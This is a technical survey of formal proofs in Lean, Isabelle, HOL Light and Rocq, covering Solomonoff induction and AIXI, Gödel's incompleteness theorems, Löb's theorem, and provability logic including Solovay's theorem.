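For *w* = 2^(−1000), the total is at most 347, so the expected number of steps at which M's prediction is off by at least 0.1 is at most about 34,700. The bound does not carry over well to approximations of M. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that a predictor within KL divergence η of the universal mixture can have error of order η · 2^(K(μ)).

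By June, Milovanov's library had lower semicomputable semimeasures, mixtures and domination lemmas. The November page also lists Solomonoff induction and the prediction of selected bits, but it does not state the error bound, so a user would need to check the constants in the code. The page also describes a related predictor that, given *x*, chooses the computable measure Q that minimizes 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(*x*), trading off the simplicity of the hypothesis against its fit. The library includes a proof that the expected sum of this predictor's squared errors is finite for every computable source.

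The negative logarithm of M(*x*) resembles monotone complexity, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with *x*, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that the two do not agree even up to a constant. A library therefore needs both definitions and cannot directly transfer results from one to the other.

### Combining real numbers with programs

Mathlib has extensive theories of measures and of computable functions, but they cannot be combined directly. Its definition of a computable function requires inputs and outputs that can be encoded as natural numbers, and the real numbers are uncountable, so they have no such encoding. A lower semicomputable semimeasure therefore consists of a real-valued function, a program that lists rational lower bounds, and a proof that the bounds converge to the function.

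Every construction then requires two arguments. The universal mixture, for example, can be defined in one line as a sum of real numbers, but proving that it is lower semicomputable also requires writing a program that runs infinitely many others in parallel and combines their bounds.

That program needs a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program for a valid semimeasure may raise its bound for *x*0 before its bound for *x*, so programs cannot be rejected because their current bounds violate the defining inequality. One remedy is to raise the bound for *x* to at least the sum of the bounds for *x*0 and *x*1, and to ignore any update that would push the bound for the empty string above 1. A formal proof must show that this leaves valid semimeasures unchanged and turns everything else into a semimeasure. The simpler approach of listing exactly the computable measures is impossible,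 just as no program can list exactly the total computable functions.

The predicted probability that the next bit after *x* is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*). Better lower bounds on the numerator raise the estimate, and better lower bounds on the denominator reduce it. The estimates converge but can move in either direction, so the prediction is not lower semicomputable in general, even though M is.

Mathlib's theorems about probability measures also do not apply directly to semimeasures. Adding the finite strings as possible outcomes turns a semimeasure into a probability measure, but then every statement about infinite sequences has to allow for sequences that stop. Normalizing M also gives a measure, but the result may no longer be lower semicomputable. Milovanov's library states many results as inequalities in [0, ∞], where infinite sums always have a value but subtraction and logarithms are less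 convenient.

Papers usually appeal to Church's thesis, under which any clearly described procedure is computable, instead of writing out programs. Kjos-Hanssen (2024) says in *Formal marginalia in computability theory* that this habit makes full formalization laborious, and so formalizes only small parts of papers.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment gives the probabilities of the percepts, given the actions so far. AIXI uses a universal mixture ξ over such environments. With *m* steps in total, its action at step *k* is the one that attains the first maximum in

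max over *a*ₖ, sum over *e*ₖ, …, max over *a*ₘ, sum over *e*ₘ of (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) · ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ),

where *a*ᵢ is an action, *e*ᵢ a percept and *r*ᵢ the reward in it. *Intuitive explanation of AIXI* discusses a similar formula. The alternation means that the agent plans to choose each later action after seeing the earlier percepts.

Suppose, for example, that two environments are equally likely. A safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 in both, and a risky lever gives 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With one step left, the agent pulls the safe lever, since the risky one gives 0.5 on average. With two steps left, it pulls the risky lever first. This reveals the environment, so the agent can then pick the better lever and get 1 or 0.6. Its total is 1.3 on average, compared with 1.2 for pulling the safe lever twice.

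*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. For any fixed ε > 0, a version that comes within ε of the best expected reward is limit computable.

The table lists the main definitions and results that each theory needs, with their status in Lean in late 2026.

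| Definition or result | First needed for | Status in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Partial recursive functions, universal function | Plain complexity | Mathlib |
| Programs as bitstrings with length bounds | Plain complexity | Milovanov's library |
| Prefix-free machines | Prefix complexity | Milovanov's library |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures, mixtures, dominance | Solomonoff's prior | Milovanov's library |
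| Chain rule for KL divergence | Solomonoff's error bound | Mathlib |
| Pinsker's inequality | Solomonoff's error bound | Separate project |
| Semimeasures on percepts, given actions | AIXI | None found |
| Alternating maxima and expectations over ξ | AIXI | None found |

The December search did not cover GitHub directly, so an unannounced repository may exist. The closest results were *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* and Shangtong Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean*, which covers the convergence of learning algorithms. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, whereas AIXI's environments may depend on the entire history. Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem allows that dependence, but it requires each step's probabilities to sum to 1, and for the semimeasures in ξ they may sum to less.

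Defining AIXI should be much easier than proving theorems about it. With finitely many actions, percepts and steps, all the maxima and sums are finite, and Lean accepts definitions that no program can compute. The main prerequisite is a version of the universal mixture that takes actions as input. Formalizing Leike and Hutter's results would take considerably more work, because it would require proving how well programs can approximate these real-valued maxima.

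## Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that any suitable theory of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some sentence. His second, published the same year, states that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Users of five proof assistants have formalized the first theorem, beginning with Shankar in 1986. The second is much harder to formalize. A separate Lean project has included proofs of both theorems for arithmetic itself since September 2024.

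### What the theorems state

A theory is a set of axioms. It proves a sentence if the sentence follows from the axioms by logic, and it refutes a sentence if it proves the negation. The theories below use the symbols 0, 1, +, ·, < and =.

- **R0** has facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 ≠ 3, and for each *n* an axiom that lists the numbers below *n*. It proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but not that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all *x* and *y*.
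- **IΣ1** has the general laws of addition, multiplication and order, together with induction for Σ1 formulas.
- **Peano arithmetic (PA)** has the same laws, with induction for all formulas.

A Σ1 formula states that some number has a property a program can check by a bounded search. "This program halts" is an example, since the number can encode a finished run.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. Σ1-soundness is the stronger condition. For example, let T be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA cannot refute that axiom, by the second theorem, so T is consistent. But the axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, since it states that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, so T is not Σ1-sound.

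Saitou and Noguchi prove both theorems assuming that the axioms of the theory T are Δ1-definable, which means roughly that a program can decide whether a sentence is an axiom.

- **First theorem.** If T is Σ1-sound and extends R0, then T neither proves nor refutes some sentence.
- **Second theorem.** If T is consistent and extends IΣ1, then T does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence expressing that T is consistent. If T is also Σ1-sound, it does not refute Con(T) either.

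The condition on the axioms is necessary. A theory that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom decides every sentence, but no program can recognize its axioms.

### Arithmetization and the diagonal lemma

A theory of arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs only if numbers stand for formulas and proofs. Arithmetization assigns every formula φ a code number ⌜φ⌝ and then builds up a definition of provability.

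1. Some formulas recognize the codes of terms and formulas. Others describe operations on codes, such as substituting a term for a variable.
2. Further formulas recognize each kind of axiom and each correct use of a rule.
3. Proof(*d*, *x*) expresses that *d* encodes a list of formulas ending with the one coded by *x*, in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones.
4. Prov(*x*) is the formula "there is a *d* such that Proof(*d*, *x*)". Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝).

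Prov is a Σ1 formula because a program can check any given proof. In what follows, Prov(σ) is short for Prov(⌜σ⌝).

A formalization has to prove that these definitions are correct, which textbooks usually treat as obvious. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2021) needs nearly 180 lines to handle the induction axioms alone, 120 of which prove that the definition is correct.

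The diagonal lemma states that for every formula θ(*x*) there is a sentence σ such that T proves σ ↔ θ(⌜σ⌝). To construct σ, let β(*x*) be the formula "θ holds of the code of the formula obtained by substituting *x* into the formula whose code is *x*", and let σ be β(⌜β⌝). Substituting ⌜β⌝ into β gives σ, so σ is equivalent to θ(⌜σ⌝).

The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Prov(*x*), gives a Gödel sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬Prov(G). The first incompleteness theorem follows for theories strong enough for the lemma to hold.

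- Suppose T proves G. Then T can check that proof by calculation, so it also proves Prov(G). But from G it proves ¬Prov(G), so T is inconsistent.
- Suppose T refutes G. Then T proves Prov(G), which is a Σ1 sentence. If T is Σ1-sound, Prov(G) is true, so T proves G as well and is again inconsistent.

Only the second half uses Σ1-soundness.

### Why the third condition is hard

The usual proof of the second theorem relies on three properties of Prov, called the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences σ and π.

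- **D1.** If T proves σ, then T proves Prov(σ).
- **D2.** T proves Prov(σ → π) → (Prov(σ) → Prov(π)).
- **D3.** T proves Prov(σ) → Prov(Prov(σ)).

In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel present the argument as repeating the first half of the proof above within T.

1. T proves G → ¬Prov(G). By D1 and D2, it also proves Prov(G) → Prov(¬Prov(G)).
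2. By D3, T proves Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G)).
3. G therefore cannot be provable without a contradiction being provable too. By D2, T proves this in the form Prov(G) → Prov(0 = 1).
4. Reversing the implication, T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(G), and hence Con(T) → G.

If T proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible for a consistent theory.

D1 and D3 look alike but require very different proofs. For D1, there is an actual proof of σ whose code is a particular number *d*, so proving Prov(σ) in T only requires verifying a calculation with *d*. For D3, *d* is unspecified, and T must prove that if *d* encodes a proof of σ, then some other number encodes a proof of Prov(σ).

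The standard method is to show that T proves α → Prov(α) for every Σ1 sentence α, by induction on the structure of α. The parts of α contain free variables, so the induction must use the more general claim that if α(*x*) holds, then T proves the sentence obtained by writing the value of *x* into α. Stating this claim in T requires defining, within T, how to write a name for an arbitrary value. Textbooks abbreviate this with special notation, and Paulson found that Boolos's well-known book misstates which variables occur in its version.

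A formalizer can avoid many explicit derivations by using a general theorem that true Σ1 sentences are provable. The theorem does not apply to formulas with free variables, so Paulson had to derive those inside the theory. Showing that substitution into a compound term acts on both of its parts took nearly 150 lines. The simplest case of the induction took about 340, and supporting facts about syntax and sequences took more than 2,800. The second incompleteness theorem added about 4,600 lines to the 7,700 for the first, so the coding that both theorems share was still the larger job.

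### Formalizations from 1986 to 2021

Shankar worked in the Boyer–Moore prover with the finite-set theory Z2 and its finite extensions. He wrote a Lisp interpreter, proved that the theory can represent whatever the interpreter computes, and wrote the coding functions as Lisp programs. This avoided the laborious task of showing separately that the theory can represent each coding function.

O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (2005) covers a weak arithmetic called NN and every extension that can represent its own axioms. O'Connor proved only that NN represents the primitive recursive functions, and then had great difficulty showing that substitution is one of them. A group of basic lemmas about substitution took 1,900 lines. Paulson later proved similar facts in two steps each, using an Isabelle package that handles the renaming of bound variables. O'Connor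 did not complete the second theorem. According to Saitou and Noguchi, the development assumes as axioms several of the facts it needs.

Harrison's HOL Light proof avoids most derivations inside the theory by working with truth. The set of provable sentences is definable in arithmetic, but by Tarski's theorem the set of true sentences is not, so the two sets differ. A theory that proves only true sentences therefore fails to prove some true ones. Harrison refined the argument to require only Σ1-soundness. The proof takes 4,400 lines, compared with 20,000 for Shankar's and 47,000 for O'Connor's, though Paulson considers such comparisons almost meaningless because the projects differ so much. Working with truth does not help much with the second theorem, which depends on what the theory can derive about itself.

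Paulson's companion paper, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), describes the Isabelle work as apparently the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. (The journal versions of the two papers date from 2014 and 2015.) Following Świerczkowski, Paulson replaced arithmetic with the theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose elements are also hereditarily finite. The theory has an axiom for the empty set, one for inserting an element into a set, and an induction scheme. It is as strong as PA and can express pairs and sequences directly, so Paulson did not have to develop number theory inside the formal system to encode them. However, a set has no unique name, since {0, 1} can be built by inserting either 0 or 1 first, and Paulson had to prove that such differences do not matter.

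Paulson also assumed that the theory's axioms are all true of these sets. Popescu and Traytel removed this assumption from the second theorem, which now requires only that the theory be consistent. They replaced about 5,000 lines of arguments about truth with a similar amount of derivation inside the theory.

Popescu and Traytel's work is mostly abstract, listing what each version of the theorems requires of a logic without fixing its formulas or coding. This exposed a gap in Jeroslow's 1973 proof, which was meant to make D2 unnecessary. Jeroslow's proof switches between two provably equivalent sentences that have different codes. One of Popescu and Traytel's repairs restores a weaker form of D2.

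Kirst and Hermes instead used synthetic computability in Rocq. If a theory proved or refuted every sentence, a program could decide any sentence by searching for a proof or a refutation. Kirst and Hermes reduced Hilbert's tenth problem to provability in arithmetic, so no such program exists. Every axiomatization that is true of the natural numbers is therefore incomplete. The argument doesn't require encoding proofs or constructing a Gödel sentence, but it also doesn't provide the formula Prov needed to state the second theorem. In *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears*, Kirst and Peters extended the approach to consistent theories by assuming a form of Church's thesis. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) applies similar methods to the theorem that no nonstandard model of PA has computable addition and multiplication.

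| Formalization | System | Theories | First theorem assumes | Second theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar | Boyer–Moore prover | Finite extensions of Z2 | Consistency | Not covered |
| O'Connor | Rocq | Extensions of NN that represent their own axioms | Consistency | Not completed |
| Harrison | HOL Light | Extensions of Robinson arithmetic | Σ1-soundness | Not covered |
| Paulson | Isabelle | Finite extensions of hereditarily finite set theory | Truth of the axioms | Truth of the axioms |
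| Popescu and Traytel | Isabelle | The same | Truth of the axioms | Consistency |
| Kirst and Hermes | Rocq | Robinson arithmetic, PA and similar theories | Truth of the axioms | Not covered |
| Saitou and Noguchi | Lean | Extensions of R0 or IΣ1 | Σ1-soundness over R0, consistency over IΣ1 | Consistency |

### Both theorems in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi's project, Formalized Formal Logic, had proofs of both theorems without `sorry` on September 4, 2024, before it contained any AI-generated code. They knew of no earlier full formalization carried out entirely in arithmetic. The main statements are:

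```lean
theorem incomplete (T : ArithmeticTheory)
    [T.Δ₁] [R₀ ≼ T] [T.SoundOnHierarchy Σ 1] : Incomplete T

theorem consistent_unprovable [Consistent T] : T ⊬ T.consistent.val
```

The square brackets contain the assumptions. The second theorem also assumes, through declarations earlier in the file, that T is Δ1-definable and extends IΣ1. `T.consistent.val` is Con(T).

For theories as weak as R0, the project uses a short argument based on computability. Any Σ1-sound extension T of R0 can represent every recursively enumerable set S by some formula ρ, meaning that T proves ρ(*n*) exactly when *n* is in S. Let S be the set of codes of formulas φ for which T proves ¬φ(⌜φ⌝). Then T proves ρ(⌜ρ⌝) exactly when it proves ¬ρ(⌜ρ⌝). Since T is consistent, it proves neither.

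**Reasoning in models.** Proving D2 and D3 directly would require writing derivations in a formal system defined inside Lean, about another copy of that system. The project avoids this by using the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which it also proves. By that theorem, IΣ1 proves every sentence that is true in all its models. The proof therefore takes an arbitrary model V of IΣ1 and uses ordinary Lean reasoning about its elements. D3 then follows from the claim that if a Σ1 sentence is true in V, some element of V satisfies, in V, the formula that defines proofs of that sentence.

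V may contain nonstandard elements, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean's induction on natural numbers does not cover them, so the proof can use only the induction that IΣ1 provides.

The project treats each number as a finite set, where *x* belongs to *y* if digit *x* in the binary expansion of *y* is 1, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it represents {0, 2, 3}. Arithmetic can then represent the finite sets that Paulson took as basic, each by exactly one number. To use this encoding, the project has to define exponentiation using only addition, multiplication and order, and prove that it has the expected properties in weak arithmetic.

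Terms, formulas and proofs are all built by applying rules repeatedly, so each kind of object can be defined as a fixed point. Let Φ(C) contain everything that one application of the rules can produce from members of C. Formalized Formal Logic proves a version of the Knaster–Tarski theorem for IΣ1, which gives a class F with Φ(F) = F. If every object depends only on parts with smaller codes, then F is Δ1-definable and facts about its members can be proved by structural induction. The project's *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* uses this construction first for terms and then for formulas.

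Con(T) must be the same sentence in every model, so the project keeps the defining formula in the structure `Blueprint`, which does not mention any model. A separate structure, `Construction`, contains the formula's meaning in V.

**Automatic definability proofs.** Each use of induction in V requires a proof that the property being proved has a suitably simple definition. Writing the defining formulas by hand would be tedious, since even the formula for exponentiation has many nested quantifiers. Aesop, a Lean tool for automatic proof search, can usually infer definability from the way the property is stated.

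**Abstract provability.** The structure `Provability` consists of a formula and a proof that it satisfies D1. Separate classes add D2, D3 and other conditions, and another supplies the diagonal lemma. Both incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem follow from these assumptions in a few steps. The project then proves that the concrete formula Prov satisfies the assumptions. Popescu and Traytel's abstract work in Isabelle also separates the abstract proofs from the concrete instance.

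### Rosser, Tarski, Church and long proofs

Rosser's version of the first theorem assumes consistency instead of Σ1-soundness, and the Lean proof requires T to extend IΣ1. It uses a modified provability predicate, roughly "σ has a proof, and no proof of ¬σ has a smaller code". If T is consistent, this predicate is true of the same sentences as Prov, but T can prove the consistency statement that uses it, because that statement reduces to a simple fact about the ordering of proofs. The second theorem therefore depends on how Prov is defined as well as on which sentences satisfy it, so readers of a formal version need to check the definition.

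The project has several other results from the same tools:

- **Tarski's theorem.** No arithmetical formula defines the set of true sentences. Otherwise the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to its own falsity.
- **Church's theorem.** No program can decide which sentences follow from a Σ1-sound extension of R0. Since finitely many axioms are enough to extend R0, no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable by logic alone. The Lean statement uses Mathlib's definition of computability.
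- **Long proofs.** For each *e*, there is a sentence that T proves, but only with proofs whose codes are at least supexp(*e*), a tower of exponentials. A text of *n* characters has a code of about 2ⁿ, so for *e* = 4 even the shortest proof has at least about 2^65,536 characters. This assumes that T is Σ1-sound.
- **Speed-up.** Suppose T does not prove σ. For any computable function *f*, some theorem π of T has a proof in T + σ so short that *f* of its code is still smaller than the code of any proof of π in T. With *f*(*x*) = 2^(*x* + 1), adding σ reduces the smallest code to less than its own logarithm.

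Saitou and Noguchi also prove that IΣ1 and PA are Σ1-sound and Δ1-definable, so the theorems apply to both without further assumptions. Users can import the results for PA directly.

### What was missing in September 2026

By Tarski's theorem, no single formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetic sentences, but for each level of complexity, such as Σ1, some formula defines truth for the sentences at that level. The project lacked these partial truth definitions, which are standard tools in the study of arithmetic. Without them, Saitou and Noguchi could not prove that PA has no finite axiomatization, and some statements in provability logic still contained `sorry`.

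Some theories have axioms that a program can list but not necessarily recognize. Craig's trick replaces such axioms with an equivalent set that a program can recognize. The project proves that T cannot prove the consistency statement for the replacement set. To get the same result for the original axioms, the project would have to prove inside arithmetic that the two sets have the same consequences.

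The most important gap for wider use is interpretability. One theory interprets another if a suitable translation turns every theorem of the second into a theorem of the first. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) interprets PA, so both incompleteness theorems carry over to ZF easily in pen-and-paper proofs. The Lean theorems apply only to theories in the language of arithmetic, and Saitou and Noguchi knew of no formalization of interpretability in any proof assistant. Paulson's version does not cover ZF either, because its induction scheme implies that every set is finite.

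Mathlib contains only some of the background. Its model theory files define first-order languages, formulas and structures, and prove the compactness theorem. The incompleteness theorems were in Saitou and Noguchi's repositories, which build on Mathlib but use a different type of formula. According to a September 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mathlib's formulas can always use equality, whereas the project's can use it only if the language has a symbol for it. Formulas can be translated between the two types, but anyone combining the incompleteness theorems with Mathlib's model theory would need those translations in Lean.

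## Löb's theorem and provability logic

A Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and in 1955 Löb showed that a suitable theory proves every such sentence (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*). The general form of Löb's result is the main axiom of Gödel–Löb logic (GL), which describes what theories of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs. By September 2026, Isabelle and Lean users had formalized Löb's theorem for actual provability predicates. The Lean project, Formalized Formal Logic, had also formalized Solovay's theorem, which states that GL proves all the general laws of provability.

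### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a theory for which the diagonal lemma holds, and let Prov satisfy the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3. Löb's theorem says that if T proves Prov(σ) → σ, then T proves σ. So T proves "if σ is provable, then σ" only for sentences σ that it already proves.

Suppose that T proves Prov(σ) → σ.

1. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(*x*) → σ, gives a sentence λ for which T proves λ ↔ (Prov(λ) → σ).
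2. By D1, T proves Prov(λ → (Prov(λ) → σ)). Applying D2 twice gives Prov(λ) → (Prov(Prov(λ)) → Prov(σ)).
3. By D3, T proves Prov(λ) → Prov(Prov(λ)). Together with step 2, this gives Prov(λ) → Prov(σ).
4. By the assumption about σ, T therefore proves Prov(λ) → σ.
5. By the equivalence in step 1, T proves λ.
6. By D1, T proves Prov(λ), and step 4 then gives σ.

If σ is 0 = 1, the assumption is that T proves its own consistency, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case. Carrying out the proof of Löb's theorem inside T gives its formalized version, Prov(Prov(σ) → σ) → Prov(σ).

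### Three results under one name

Formal proofs of "Löb's theorem" establish quite different things.

The six steps above are easy to formalize with the diagonal lemma and D1–D3 as hypotheses. Bailitis and colleagues did this in Rocq, and Saitou and Noguchi did it in Lean. The result applies to any predicate that meets these conditions but does not show that one exists.

Proving Löb's theorem for an actual provability predicate also requires proving the derivability conditions, of which D3 is the hardest. In Isabelle, Bailitis and colleagues derived the theorem for Paulson's predicate for the theory of hereditarily finite sets. In Lean, Saitou and Noguchi proved it for every Δ1-definable extension of IΣ1, including PA.

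The Rocq version is incomplete. Bailitis and colleagues added function symbols for lists to PA, defined a provability predicate in the extended theory, and proved D1 and D2, but left D3 as future work. Assuming Church's thesis, as Kirst and Peters did for the first incompleteness theorem, is not enough for Löb's theorem. That assumption gives a formula P such that T proves P(σ) exactly when T proves σ. Rosser's predicate R has the same property for PA, yet PA proves R(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1.

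The team's June 2025 slides list Paulson's proof of the second incompleteness theorem as the only formal one, although the Lean proof was already nine months old.

*Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) uses Agda, where a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type. It defines a small language inside Agda and uses □X for the type of syntax trees of that language's programs of type X. A program of type □X → X is then an interpreter, which takes code for an X and returns an X. By Löb's theorem, a language with an interpreter for X already has a program of type X. A consistent language of this kind therefore cannot have an interpreter for every type, because an interpreter for the empty type would give it a program of the empty type.

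The paper has three versions of the theorem, each with weaker assumptions than the one before.

- In a version of 12 lines, Löb's theorem is itself a rule of the language. A translation into Agda shows that adding the rule causes no contradiction.
- A version of about a hundred lines assumes a quine, here a type that can refer to its own syntax tree. The quine takes the place of λ, and the proof follows the six steps above.
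- The accompanying code constructs the quine, but assumes a built-in function that turns a syntax tree into a quotation of itself.

These proofs do not involve arithmetic or number codes, so they establish nothing about provability in PA. The paper also applies the theorem to programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which matters for agent foundations.

### GL and its models

The formulas of GL consist of letters *p*, *q* and so on, the contradiction ⊥, implication, and the box □. ¬A is short for A → ⊥, and ⊤ for ¬⊥. One reads □A as "T proves A". The axioms are:

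- all propositional tautologies
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A, known as Löb's axiom

There are two rules. From A and A → B one may infer B, and from A one may infer □A.

The second axiom corresponds to D2, Löb's axiom to the formalized version of Löb's theorem, and the rule for □ to D1. The counterpart of D3, □A → □□A, follows from the other axioms and rules, but Saitou and Noguchi made it an axiom anyway to avoid what they call a "tedious puzzle". GL does not include □A → A. With that axiom, it would prove ¬□⊥ and then □¬□⊥, which means that T proves its own consistency.

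A Kripke model for GL is a finite set of worlds with a relation "*y* is accessible from *x*" that is transitive and never holds between a world and itself. The model also specifies which propositional letters are true at each world. □A is true at *x* if A is true at every world accessible from *x*, so every □A is true at a world that has no accessible worlds.

Löb's axiom holds in all these models. Suppose □A is false at *x*. Among the worlds accessible from *x* where A is false, choose a world *y* from which no such world is accessible. Then □A is true at *y* but A is false, so □A → A is false at *y* and □(□A → A) is false at *x*. The formula □*p* → *p* fails in a model that has only one world, if *p* is false there.

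The completeness theorem states that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) formalized it in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*. Textbook proofs for other modal logics use infinite sets of formulas as worlds. This method fails for GL, because an infinite set can be consistent in GL without any model satisfying all of it. Maggesi and Perini Brogi instead used finite lists of subformulas of the given formula and their negations. They also had to derive about 120 lemmas within GL, many of which textbooks skip.

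### A prover that runs and one that does not

The completeness proof gives a decision procedure, since any formula of size *n* that GL does not prove fails in some model with at most 2ⁿ worlds. Checking every model up to that size would be too slow to be practical. Maggesi and Perini Brogi first tried using HOL Light's general first-order prover to check whether a formula holds in all the relevant models, but it could not even prove Löb's axiom for A = ⊥.

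They then used a calculus by Negri that tries to build a countermodel step by step. To make □A false at *x*, it adds a new world *y*, accessible from *x*, where A is false and □A is true. This is safe because one can always choose the last world where A fails, as in the argument above. For Löb's axiom, the search starts with a world *x* where □(□*p* → *p*) is true and □*p* is false. It adds a world *y* where *p* is false and □*p* is true. But □*p* → *p* must also be true at *y*, so *p* must be true there. This contradiction ends the search and proves the axiom. For □*p* → *p*, the search stops without a contradiction at a single world where *p* is false, which is the countermodel.

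The HOL Light tactic automates this search. It returns either a HOL Light theorem stating that GL proves the formula or the information needed to build a countermodel. The code comes with HOL Light. According to Saitou and Noguchi, a later HOL Light library called HOLMS extends the approach to other modal logics, including Grzegorczyk's logic Grz.

Saitou and Noguchi formalized the same calculus in Lean, but their version cannot run as a tactic. Lean accepts a recursive definition of this kind only with a proof that it terminates, and the form that made this proof possible is unsuitable for computation. The HOL Light code relies on Negri's pen-and-paper proof of termination and on the assumption that the code implements the calculus correctly. The Lean guarantee is therefore stronger, but the HOL Light tool is more useful for checking a formula. An error in the HOL Light search could make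 it run forever or return a bad countermodel, but could not produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks every theorem.

A Lean user has to supply a derivation or a countermodel by hand. To make countermodels easier to enter, the project includes a version of completeness for models whose worlds are the numbers 0 to *n* − 1. A user could find a countermodel in HOL Light and then check it in Lean.

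### Solving self-referential equations

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to their own provability. GL can often describe them without self-reference. Suppose that every occurrence of *p* in A(*p*) is inside a □. By the fixed-point theorem, there is a formula D that does not contain *p*, uses only the other letters of A, and satisfies

GL proves D ↔ A(D).

Any two solutions are provably equivalent. The condition on *p* is essential, since *p* ↔ ¬*p* has no solution.

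For A(*p*) = ¬□*p*, a fixed point is a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. The solution is ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of T. Checking this requires showing that □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are equivalent.

- Since ⊥ implies everything, □⊥ implies □¬□⊥.
- ¬□⊥ is the formula □⊥ → ⊥, so the converse is □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, which is Löb's axiom for A = ⊥.

Other equations have equally short solutions.

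| *p* is equivalent to | Solution | Meaning of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| ¬□*p* | ¬□⊥ | T is consistent |
| □*p* | ⊤ | A trivial truth (Henkin's case) |
| □¬*p* | □⊥ | T is inconsistent |
| □*p* → *q* | □*q* → *q* | If T proves *q*, then *q* (the sentence λ in Löb's proof) |

Saitou and Noguchi formalized the general fixed point theorem in Lean. They derive it from the Craig interpolation property, which says that if GL proves A → B, then GL also proves A → C and C → B for some formula C containing only letters common to A and B. Lean can compute the interpolant and the fixed point from a derivation in the project's sequent calculus, but the user must enter that derivation by hand.

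The uniqueness part of the Lean theorem compares modal formulas, so it does not directly cover an arithmetical sentence G from the diagonal lemma. A short extra argument covers the case where G is a Gödel sentence. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows that T proves Con(T) → G. Conversely, T proves that if 0 = 1 is provable then so is G, so T proves ¬Prov(G) → Con(T). Since T also proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov(G), it proves G ↔ Con(T).

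### Solovay's theorem

A realization assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter and extends to all modal formulas by translating □A as Prov applied to the translation of A. For example, if *p* stands for 0 = 1, then □*p* → *p* becomes a statement of T's consistency.

Let T be a Σ1-sound, Δ1-definable theory that extends IΣ1. By Solovay's theorem, GL proves A if and only if T proves the translation of A under every realization. The "only if" half follows from the derivability conditions and the formalized version of Löb's theorem. For the converse, Solovay turned a finite countermodel of A into arithmetical sentences.

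1. Suppose GL does not prove A. Then A is false at some world 1 of a finite model in which every other world is accessible from 1. Number the worlds from 1 to *n*, and add a world 0 from which all of them are accessible.
2. Define a process in arithmetic that starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever a number encodes a proof in T that the process does not end at world *j*, and *j* is accessible from the current world, the process moves to *j*. This definition refers to the process itself, so it requires the diagonal lemma. The process can never return to a world, so it makes at most *n* moves.
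3. Let Sᵢ be the sentence "the process ends at world *i*". Let each letter stand for the disjunction of the Sᵢ for the worlds *i* where that letter is true.
4. For each *i* from 1 to *n*, T proves that Sᵢ implies the translation of every subformula of A that is true at *i*, and the negation of the translation of every one that is false. In the case of □, T proves the following: if the process ends at *i*, then T proves that it ends at some world accessible from *i*, but T cannot rule out any particular one. A proof ruling out *j* would have sent the process to *j*.
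5. The process in fact stays at 0. If it ended at a later world *i*, T would have proved that it does not end there. T could also verify by calculation that the process reaches *i*, so it would prove the false Σ1 sentence that the process moves on from *i*.
6. Suppose T proved the translation of A. Since A is false at world 1, T would also prove that the process does not end there. The process would then move to 1, which contradicts step 5.

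The countermodel for □*p* → *p* has one world, where *p* is false. The construction therefore translates *p* as a contradiction, and the unprovable translation of the whole formula is again the statement that T is consistent.

Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proof became free of `sorry` on April 6, 2025, and contained no AI-generated code at that point. They knew of no earlier formalization of the arithmetical side of provability logic in any proof assistant. The embedding needs a model with a root, like world 1 above, so the completeness theorem in HOL Light would not have been enough. Saitou and Noguchi also proved versions of the diagonal lemma for several sentences at once and for formulas with parameters.

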